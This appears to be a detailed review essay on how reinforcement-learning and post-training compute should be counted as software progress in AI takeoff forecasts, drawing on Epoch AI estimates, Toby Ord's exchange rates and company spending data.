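Eth and Davidson warn that past software progress happened while compute was growing rapidly, and that this growth may explain part of the progress. They therefore lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 with fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden make their reductions from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 1.7 for the same reason. The second reduction is based on two estimates for image classifiers. OpenAI found that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI found a doubling time of nine months with a method that also credits algorithms for gains at new scales. According to a footnote in the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the correction is imperfect because the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time.

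Neither reduction accounts for the growth of RL compute, which raises r if forecasters count its gains as software, as Davidson's earlier model did. A company with fixed hardware could not keep making those gains. It could move chips to RL from pretraining or from serving customers, but only until RL used all of them, and post-training may already use more than half of all compute at the leading companies.

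RL could still scale during a software explosion, because more efficient software lets the same chips generate more attempts. A footnote in the forum version similarly treats synthetic data as a technique that increases effective training compute. But AI researchers would have to find those efficiencies first, whereas in 2024 and 2025 companies could buy more chips or move them from other uses.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they don't separate post-training from pretraining, and say that as far as they can tell, this doesn't bias their results in either direction. That is reasonable for their published numbers, because the initial 1.4 comes from computer vision, they extrapolate the pace of 2020–2024, and most of the post-training techniques they had in mind needed little compute. They also thought a shortage of experiment compute would hamper post-training less than pretraining.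 That argument is weaker now that RL is done at large scale, because a realistic test of an RL method can also require a lot of compute.

Tadepalli re-estimated the returns from more recent data, which RL may have affected. His model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

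For capability, he attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons since 2023 to software, a share he takes from Whitfill and colleagues. RL could easily make that share too high, but the share would have to fall to about 13% before his central estimate of the returns dropped below 1. The efficiency estimate relies mainly on how quickly the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond has fallen. If developers reach that score with smaller models by giving them much more RL, the additional training compute looks like an efficiency gain, and an overstatement of only 7% would put the returns below 1.

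### When no amount of old compute is enough

Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a new paradigm. They consider a new paradigm more likely and say it would bring massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". A reader commenting on the forum version objected that this seemed impossible, because effective compute rises by definition whenever capability does. The reader wondered whether they meant an infinite increase, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

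Davidson replied that the answer depends on the method used to measure progress. He imagined a paradigm in which each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. The same progress might raise effective compute by more than ten OOMs when measured with today's methods, but look like an efficiency gain of only a couple of OOMs when measured within the new paradigm.

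His answer covers cases where the old method could eventually catch up, but not the infinite case the reader raised, where it never could. Reasoning training may be a mild example of either. Epoch AI thought that spending o1's RL compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. If much more pretraining would have produced the same abilities, the gain is a large but finite increase in S. If pretraining alone could never produce some of those abilities, S has no finite value for them, and neither does any r calculated from S.

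Davidson and Houlden's own unit avoids part of this difficulty, because an ability that the old method could never produce might still help research as much as some number of additional copies. But Tadepalli doubts that such a number always exists. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore tracks which tasks AI can do separately from how cheaply it does them. If RL has mainly made models able to do new research tasks, its gains belong in the first measure, and running more copies of older models would not match them.

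## Reasoning training counted as algorithmic progress: Epoch's estimates

Davidson and Houlden based their adjustment for post-training on judgement, because nobody had measured how much post-training adds to software progress. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to measure this for the first reasoning models, and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of roughly tenfold on benchmarks that suit reasoning.

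### Reading a gain off a curve

For o1, the question is how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to reach the same score. Ho and Berg worked it out in three steps:

1. They collected scores and training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of pretraining compute.
2. They paired a reasoning model with the model it probably grew out of, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
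3. They found where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided the compute at that point by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

The gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond is about ninefold. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest MATH problems and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. They also paired GPT-4o with o1-preview and o3. Across the three benchmarks, the gains for the early reasoning models were on the order of tenfold.

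Epoch AI could use few other model families. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Epoch lacked compute estimates for Gemini. That left Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing them gave gains from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

The pairings are guesses. Ho and Berg considered GPT-4o and o3 the most speculative pair, since OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1. Evidence from November 2026 strengthens the case for using that pair. OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of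 127 and 149. Better pretraining therefore doesn't seem to explain o3's higher score, whatever its base model was.

### What else is in the factor of ten

Reasoning models also write much longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with "extended thinking" switched off, and switching it on multiplies the output by another 10 to 20. Because the same model runs in both modes, Ho and Berg could divide the gain between training and longer thinking, and they found the contributions about equal. For a tenfold gain, that means a factor of about 3.2 from each. A forecaster whose model has a separate term for inference compute, as GATE does, should count only the 3.2 from training as software efficiency, and perhaps less, since the model writes longer answers even with extended thinking off.

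Progress in pretraining biases the result in the other direction. The curve is fitted as if later GPT models beat earlier ones only because they used more compute. They also had better algorithms and data, so the curve overstates how much compute raises scores, and a given rise appears to need less extra compute than it really would. Ho and Berg warn that this could make their estimate too low. But the estimate would be too high if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had newer training data than its predecessor, or if test questions had leaked into that data.

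Ho and Berg note that for very large gains, the hypothetical larger model could not exist, because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. A tenfold gain avoids this problem, since GPT-4.5 was a scale-up of about that size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, puts RL on checkable tasks among the changes that are important but "not really quantifiable" as efficiency.

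### Benchmarks with little or no gain

The gain varies widely between benchmarks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models barely improved on the earlier trend on GeoBench, where a model guesses the coordinates where a photo was taken, or on a creative fiction benchmark. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

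Ho and Berg tentatively suggest that mathematics answers are easy to check, so developers can train on them, whereas a short story is hard to grade and a photo tests the model's vision. But reasoning models did better on another visual test, and o1 beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 is known for its writing and was probably trained with more compute.

The 10% figure probably understates how many real tasks see no benefit, because benchmark designers favour questions with definite answers. The tasks that see no benefit matter more than the average gain when forecasting full automation, because in Davidson's model and in GATE, full automation arrives only when AI can do the hardest tasks. If RL hardly helps with those, applying a tenfold rise in S to every task makes the forecast date too early.

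### An invention that became an expense

Ho and Berg call this algorithmic progress because it took so little extra compute. They thought the reasoning models in their sample had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. Even a full 20% increase would leave a factor of 8.3 in a tenfold gain that extra compute cannot explain. Forecasters had also counted earlier post-training methods as software, and a 2023 study by Davidson and others had estimated that most of those were each equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. The method also spread the way ideas do, with DeepSeek coming close to o1 within months using less training compute.

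RL's use of compute later grew. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the RL run for o3 took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4. This is hard to reconcile with Ho and Berg's 20% estimate, which was also meant to cover o3. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, but on Denain and Wu's main assumptions that explains only about a twofold difference, so one of the two guesses is probably wrong.

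To see how the multiplier changes as RL compute grows, suppose that a first RL run uses 2% of pretraining compute and brings a tenfold gain. Suppose also that each further tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the gain, and that the method stays the same after the first run.

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Compute-equivalent gain | Rise in total training compute for this step |
|---|---|---|
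| 2% | 10 | 1.02 times |
| 20% | 20 | 1.18 times |
| 200% | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 2,000% | 80 | 7 times |

The gain in the first row comes from an invention. The second still looks like one, since the gain doubles with 18% more compute. By the last row, the same doubling requires a sevenfold increase in total training compute. A forecaster who enters all four gains under S has recorded three doublings of software efficiency during a period with no new ideas. With only one reasoning model per family, the calculation cannot separate the effect of the invention from the effect of added compute. Separating them would take at least two runs of the same method with different amounts of RL compute.

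Recent post-training looks more like the lower rows. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers deliberately introduced no new post-training algorithms. They built automated systems that generate tasks and practice environments, and they attribute essentially all of the gains to the scale, variety and checkability of those tasks and environments. This counts against treating the gains as new algorithms, but it doesn't show that compute alone produced them, because people had to design the systems.

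### Greenblatt's accounting

Greenblatt begins with Epoch AI's older finding that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss falls about threefold a year. This measure captures better optimisers and architectures, which lower loss, but misses much of what makes a model useful. RL, longer context and better inference code can all improve a model's work without changing its loss.

He therefore gives two rates. For useful tasks, such as writing software autonomously with a generous inference budget, he estimates that algorithms had improved by about 4.5 times a year over the previous two years. For loss alone, he guesses somewhat less than three times a year, since companies had turned their attention to RL and data. Multiplying 4.5 by the 3.5 times a year he forecasts for training compute means effective compute grows about 16 times a year. Lifland cites the 4.5 figure in *Recent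 and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, his notes for the AI Futures Project.

Greenblatt's 4.5 is a rough judgment based on comparing recent gains with what extra compute seemed to produce, and he says he would be sympathetic to much higher figures. The number also depends on the choice of tasks, because competition programming had improved far more than most others. If loss efficiency improved threefold a year, his two rates leave a factor of 1.5 a year for improvements that loss does not measure, or 2.25 over two years. That is well below Ho and Berg's factor of ten. The two estimates are compatible if reasoning training helped much less with ordinary software work than with mathematics and science questions, but Greenblatt's figure may be too low.

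He is more precise about which gains belong under algorithms at all. OpenAI probably had to build many new environments to get from o1 to o3, and he sorts that kind of work by how it was done:

- Writing better code to filter data resembles other algorithmic research.
- If a company gets more environments by running AI models for longer to generate them, the cost belongs with training compute, as a kind of self-play.
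- Paying large numbers of people to build environments by hand is neither. It does not multiply the value of training compute, a company can keep accumulating environments by spending money, and the result does not reduce to a few ideas or a small amount of code.

Ho's 2026 guide for Epoch AI uses a different definition. He prefers "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because he thinks better data accounts for most of the progress, and he includes the billions of dollars companies spend on data and RL environments. Both definitions are workable, but they lead to different forecasts. If bought environments are part of S, a model that makes S depend on research effort will predict that automated researchers can immediately produce more of them. On Greenblatt's view, the supply would depend on money and human labour, at least until AI can build good environments itself.

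### Gains that depend on scale

In his guide, Ho also questions whether an invention yields a fixed gain, such as tenfold, regardless of the size of the training run. Software progress of ten times a year would amount to a factor of a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models are not that different in design. He suggests that better data explains part of the gain, and that some inventions become more valuable as training runs grow.

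His main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which retrained old and new designs at small scale. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer. By extrapolation, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone made training 352 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget for 2023.

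A rough calculation shows how this inflates yearly rates. In the experiment that Ho plots, the Transformer's advantage grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold, so it rose in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.42. If compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage grows by a factor of 4^0.42, or about 1.8, each year, even if nobody invents anything after the Transformer. A method that infers software progress from scores and compute will count this growth as continuing software progress. Ho cautions that the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, and that the study did not test post-training.

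The benefit of reasoning training probably depends on scale too. Ho thinks it would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and he reads the results of Khatri and colleagues as showing that better RL algorithms change the slope of the training curve. The factor of ten would then apply to GPT-4o-sized models with the RL runs of 2024. It could grow as either pretraining or RL compute increases, and the added gain would come from using an existing method on new hardware.

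Ho concludes that takeoff researchers have credited too much past software progress to research effort, because no model he knows of explicitly treats growth in training compute as a source of that progress. Correcting this lowers r, while his higher estimate of the overall rate of progress raises it. On balance, he came to see a software intelligence explosion as less likely. He leaves open one important exception, which is that if better data drives most of the progress, AI researchers might keep it going on fixed hardware by building better RL environments.

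### Separating post-training from pretraining

Ho's best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He does not divide this estimate between pretraining and post-training.

Most available estimates mix the two stages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that capability equals k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of a model's software. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year among leading models, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Across the three model families used to set k, this factor ranges from 1 to 50. As in Halstead's regression, the software term, here b, includes any benefit from RL that is out of proportion to its compute.

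Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a cleaner estimate for pretraining. They trained small models on each combination of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. Dividing Ho's tenfold yearly estimate by 1.9 would leave more than fivefold a year for post-training. Dividing it by the older threefold estimate for pretraining would leave 3.3. Neither remainder is a reliable measurement. Patel and Han used models that were tiny by current standards, and they suspect that data improvements matter less for large ones.

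OpenAI's loss record also suggests that post-training accounts for a large share of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. But pretraining software may still have improved, since OpenAI may have reached the same loss with much less compute.

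Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, makes the comparison using capability instead of compute. Since the first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If progress would have continued at the slower rate without reasoning, then reasoning accounts for more than half of recent progress. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because companies that put their best methods into reasoning models had less reason to improve the others. The 8-point gap also combines the effects of the invention of reasoning training, the growth of RL compute and longer thinking, so forecasters cannot use it to determine how much of the gap would continue if RL spending stopped growing faster than the rest of the budget.

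## Reinforcement learning as a separate input: Epoch's convergence projection and Ord's exchange rates

Two analyses from 2025 treat RL compute as a separate input, with a different growth rate and return from pretraining compute. Josh You of Epoch AI asked how long RL compute could keep growing so fast, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked how much each increase improved capability. A forecaster who gives RL its own term needs an answer to both questions, though neither analysis includes a full timeline model.

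### Tenfold every few months

Josh You made his projection for Epoch AI in May 2025. He based his estimate of growth on a graph OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, which plotted scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. o3 had used ten times as much as o1, which came out four months earlier. He took the graph to show RL compute rather than total training compute, because the first version of o1 on it used 1/10,000 as much compute as o3 and still scored around 25%. A model with so little total training would probably have failed.

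For the absolute amount of RL compute, he had to look at other developers:

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% |

R1 seemed the best guide to o1, since the two had similar benchmark scores. The figure for R1 came from his colleague Ege Erdil, who estimated that DeepSeek had generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. The other two models had first learned to imitate reasoning written by R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, so they may have needed less RL of their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave a hint in January 2025, when he wrote that every company still spent little on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies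 were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions.

The largest training runs were then above 10^26 FLOP, and total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute at the frontier was near R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, it was 2.2 OOMs below the largest runs. Growing tenfold every four months, it would gain 3 OOMs a year while the total gained 0.6, so it would catch up in 11 months. Catching up would take eight months if RL compute grew tenfold every three months, and 15 if it did so every five. Josh You's estimate was "perhaps within a year". After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total, which is why Kokotajlo expects headwinds.

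He was less sure about capability. Progress in reasoning models might slow along with growth in RL compute, or it might continue if better data and algorithms had caused most of it. It could also stall sooner if companies ran short of suitable problems.

Later figures suggest that RL for R1 used less compute than Erdil estimated. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining the base model, so RL used 5.5% as much chip time. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, 147,000 chip-hours would yield only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still below Erdil's estimate. At the 5 to 20% of full speed that Epoch AI assumes for RL, R1 used between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1 to 3% of pretraining. If o1 was similar, frontier models started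 with less RL compute than Erdil assumed, and convergence would take four to seven months longer.

### RL's share by 2026

In June 2025 SemiAnalysis described RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart on which RL compute looked about as large as pretraining compute. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. By January 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the companies had concentrated on scaling RL and were getting major gains from it. Its estimate for late 2026, reproduced by Lambert, has Anthropic and OpenAI together using about eight times as much compute for RL and other post-training as for pretraining. The estimate probably includes compute for experiments.

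Some single models are similarly lopsided. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor says that 85% of the compute for its coding model went to additional training and RL. That includes some further pretraining, so RL's own share is lower. Cursor also built the model on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and starting from another company's model makes a high share for later training more likely.

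Xiaomi, by contrast, spent much less on RL than on pretraining. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that RL for the larger model cost $2.6 million, but gives no cost for its pretraining, which took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. On H800-class chips rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour and run at 15 to 35% of peak speed, as Denain and Wu assume, pretraining would have cost between $9 million and $43 million, which puts the cost of RL at 6 to 28% of that. Convergence has therefore come at different times for different developers, and Xiaomi could still increase its RL spending several times over without doubling the total cost of training.

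The projection was about right for the leading companies. xAI seems to have reached convergence within months, and the others by some time in 2026. The fourfold growth rate after convergence also looks reasonable for a leading company, but it is too high for the industry. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at four times a year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold at about 2.5 times a year. A company can increase its computing power faster than the chip supply grows only by taking a larger share of that supply.

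Any resulting slowdown in capability growth is harder to find. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has an ECI score of 149, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is a gain of 12 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI finds for the best models since reasoning training began, and twice the rate for models without reasoning. Better tasks and methods may have made up for slower growth in RL compute. Or convergence may be too recent to affect the scores, especially at companies that could still move chips from pretraining to RL.

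### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's flagship models of 2025 show how abruptly a company can change the balance between pretraining and post-training. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but very likely took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that this was possible because post-training started from a low base. Until late 2024, most language models got about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Reasoning techniques then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and that the new techniques could match its overall performance with $20 million and $2 million.

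OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Large-scale post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and tasks that people have to design and collect. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and the public had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Its total spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run was smaller.

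A one-pool forecast that counts only the final training run needs a large jump in software efficiency (S) to account for GPT-5. In Epoch AI's illustration, training cost falls from $202 million to $22 million with performance unchanged, so S has to rise about ninefold. Adding a separate term for RL would not remove this jump, because post-training costs $2 million in both cases and only the method differs. The term would help account for later progress, when OpenAI put more compute into the new method.

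Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. Once post-training was no longer a small part of the total, tripling it would cost almost as much as tripling the whole budget, and OpenAI would have to return to larger training runs. Cursor, for example, has announced that it and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, instead of starting from someone else's base model again.

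### Ord's reading of two slopes

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 with two graphs of its AIME score, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Toby Ord compared their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about two orders of magnitude, as a labeled version confirms. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

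RL therefore added roughly half as much per OOM, so the same gain takes about twice as many OOMs of RL as of inference. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. The second figure depends on his rounding the ratio of the slopes to a half. At the unrounded rate of 33 points per two OOMs, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 OOMs of RL, or about 4,300 times as much compute.

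Ord checks this in two ways. First, OpenAI's later graph for o3, which Josh You also used, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL compute, almost the same slope. Second, if the rule is right, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 should be worth about as much as tripling the inference. In OpenAI's comparison, o3 reaches the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on a software engineering test and on GPQA Diamond, which Ord says would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But he does not know how much RL GPT-5 had, so this comparison cannot test the rule.

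The estimate of RL's slope comes from two training graphs from one company, both for the same kind of mathematics test, and the only independent check with a known increase in RL is the comparison of o1 with o3. Ord has better evidence for the inference slope, which he also finds in Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. A forecaster would ideally compare separately planned RL runs of different sizes, each with tasks and settings suited to its budget, but the RL graphs only show progress during training.

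In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord had also argued on theoretical grounds that RL gives a poor return because the model gets very little to learn from. Pretraining provides a correct answer for every token, whereas in RL a model may write thousands of tokens for one score. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A commenter on his essay pointed out that this can't explain the slope of RL's curve, because always needing 10,000 times as much compute would shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic graph without flattening it.

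The curve can be flatter only if RL becomes less efficient as it proceeds, and longer attempts could have that effect. Ord replied that in one of DeepSeek's experiments, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A gain that depends on the logarithm of the number of steps then rises half as fast per OOM of compute as it would if length stayed constant. The commenter agreed, and guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many OOMs as pretraining, compared with the three times that Ord's figures imply. If longer attempts are the cause, developers could partly fix the problem by limiting their length.

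### A rate between RL and pretraining

Ord gets his figure of three by adding another exchange rate. A 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and the 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson both suggest that 100 times as much training does about as much as 1,000 times as much inference. Two OOMs of training are therefore worth three of inference, which are worth six of RL. On these figures, a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining, would take a million times as much RL.

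This makes b, the number of OOMs of pretraining that one OOM of RL is worth in the formula with a separate RL term, two divided by six, or one third. That value depends heavily on the exchange rate between inference and training. GATE assumes that one OOM of training is worth two OOMs of inference, with a range from one to four. Combined with Ord's rate between RL and inference, this gives a b of one quarter, with a range from one eighth to one half. If RL has twice the slope that Ord found and his other assumptions hold, b is two thirds.

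If b is one third, RL compute that grows tenfold every four months adds as much each year as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If it grows fourfold a year, it adds only as much as 0.2 OOMs of pretraining compute. So far, the growth rate of RL compute has mattered more than the exact value of b.

Company budgets are a rough check. If the formula holds and a company divides a fixed budget well, it should spend b times as much on RL as on pretraining. If b is one third, RL gets a quarter of the total. That share is in line with Xiaomi's spending and with the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, in which the best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% to 28% across model sizes. But xAI's roughly equal split implies a b of about 1, and the SemiAnalysis estimate implies a much higher one.

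Leading companies' high spending on RL is only weak evidence against b = 1/3. They may have found that RL works better than Ord thinks, but they also have other reasons to favour it. A company can reuse one pretrained model for several rounds of RL, as OpenAI did, so its pretraining budget looks small in any one year. It may have run out of good text, or want a small model that is cheap to run. RL can also teach skills that ordinary text does not contain, such as working in a particular software environment, which the formula does not account for.

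The early rush into RL is also consistent with both views. According to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, which implies a b of at least 1 at the start. But when RL is 1% of pretraining, tripling it raises total training compute by only 2%. Even at Ord's rate, that is as useful as increasing pretraining 1.4 times, so any sensible company would have done it.

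### A million times more for twice the price

Ord estimates that by late 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. If pretraining costs one unit, raising RL from a millionth of a unit to a whole unit takes the total from just over 1 to 2. The next tenfold increase in RL takes the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. Raising RL another millionfold from one unit would multiply the total by 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million.

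He illustrates this with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. The company would have to replace each chip with five data centres the size of the original and then use five years of the world's electricity production. He concludes that scaling up RL cannot deliver even one more gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The past millionfold is partly a guess. OpenAI's graphs cover four OOMs, some of them within the training of o1, and no company has published the rest. A smaller figure would change little, because the point depends only on RL having started very low and ended near the size of pretraining. The conclusion about the next gain depends much more on b. Starting from equal spending, a gain worth 100 times the pretraining would require these increases if it came from RL alone:

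| Value of b | Increase in RL compute | Increase in total compute | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1,000,000 times | 500,000 times | 9.5 |
| 2/3 | 1,000 times | 500 times | 4.5 |
| 1 | 100 times | 50 times | 2.8 |

At one third, the gain is unattainable, since nobody expects budgets to grow fourfold a year for a decade. At two thirds, it is very expensive, and a company would do better to spend more on pretraining too.

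Ord's confidence in the conclusion has varied. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, his essay from a month before the paper, allowed for another tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. The paper allows for 10 or 100 times. The essay ended by suggesting that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, while the paper says they "may be losing" it. Ord told a reader that the essay's wording was stronger than he had intended.

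### What inference cannot buy

Lifland tested Ord's rates against GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the discussion of the AI Futures Model. In that model, GPT-5 has four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-4. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 should be able to match GPT-5 with six OOMs of extra inference if the gain came from pretraining, or two if it came from RL. METR's results suggest that it can't. GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets beyond two hours. The two models cost roughly the same for a ten-minute task, but no practical amount of inference would let GPT-4o, let alone GPT-4, complete a two-hour one.

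This is a strong objection to using a single exchange rate in forecasts, because timeline models are about long tasks. It does not show that RL scales well, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in many ways and Lifland compares them on effective compute as a whole. But pretraining changed little between the two models, so RL and other post-training probably account for much of the difference.

Ord replied to similar comments that he had already included this benefit. In his view, RL both raises the score for an answer of a given length and lets a model make good use of much longer answers. His 10,000-to-100 rate measures the first effect. He thinks the second is more important, based on a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on the hardest MATH problems, and he attributes 6 points to RL at equal length and 28 to chains of thought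 up to 30 times as long. Ho and Berg's split was more even, but they credited training with everything the newer model could do with extended thinking off, even though its answers were already longer in that mode.

On this reading, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. If RL determines how far extra inference keeps helping, then the two are partly complements, and it makes little sense to ask how much of one would replace the other once inference alone has stopped working. Neither side can tell from the published graphs how much further each additional OOM of RL extends the useful length. One commenter expected the next three OOMs of RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last three, which Ord's slopes don't rule out.

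### Turning inference into training

If RL helps mainly by letting models think for longer, users pay for the benefit each time they use the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first, but argues that the price soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, something that costs 1,000 times too much today becomes affordable in three to four years.

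Part of the fall comes from using inference output as training data. A developer lets a model think for a long time, checks the answers, and trains a model to produce the good ones more directly. A commenter on Ord's work used this point to dispute the idea that inference is a permanent cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, after a first stage of RL, DeepSeek had the model answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in total, for supervised training. Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning were trained on other models' output, which helps explain their good scores with so little RL.

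The method needs some way to recognise good answers, and it is better at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at adding new ones. Epoch AI warns that models trained this way tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that very small models may never become good general agents. Still, the method weakens Ord's contrast between training compute, which is spent once, and inference compute, which is spent with every use. It also makes compute harder to classify, since the compute that generated the answers could count as inference or as training.

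Epoch AI also objects that the slope of RL can change. In one experiment, at a far smaller scale than o1's, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget. Both points suggest that Ord's graphs understate what RL can do now.

### The parts that hold up

Ord's strongest point is that RL could at first be scaled up with little effect on the total compute budget, and that this period was bound to end. The argument depends only on RL's low starting share of the budget, and Josh You reached the same conclusion without using an exchange rate. Evidence from 2026 supports it for the leading companies. Forecasters should not extend the 2024 and 2025 growth in RL compute beyond the date when RL became a large part of the budget.

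Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of RL's benefit comes through longer answers. It also agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, paying for that thinking is often more efficient than doing more RL. The first AI able to do a given job may therefore be too expensive to use widely, though perhaps only for a year or two.

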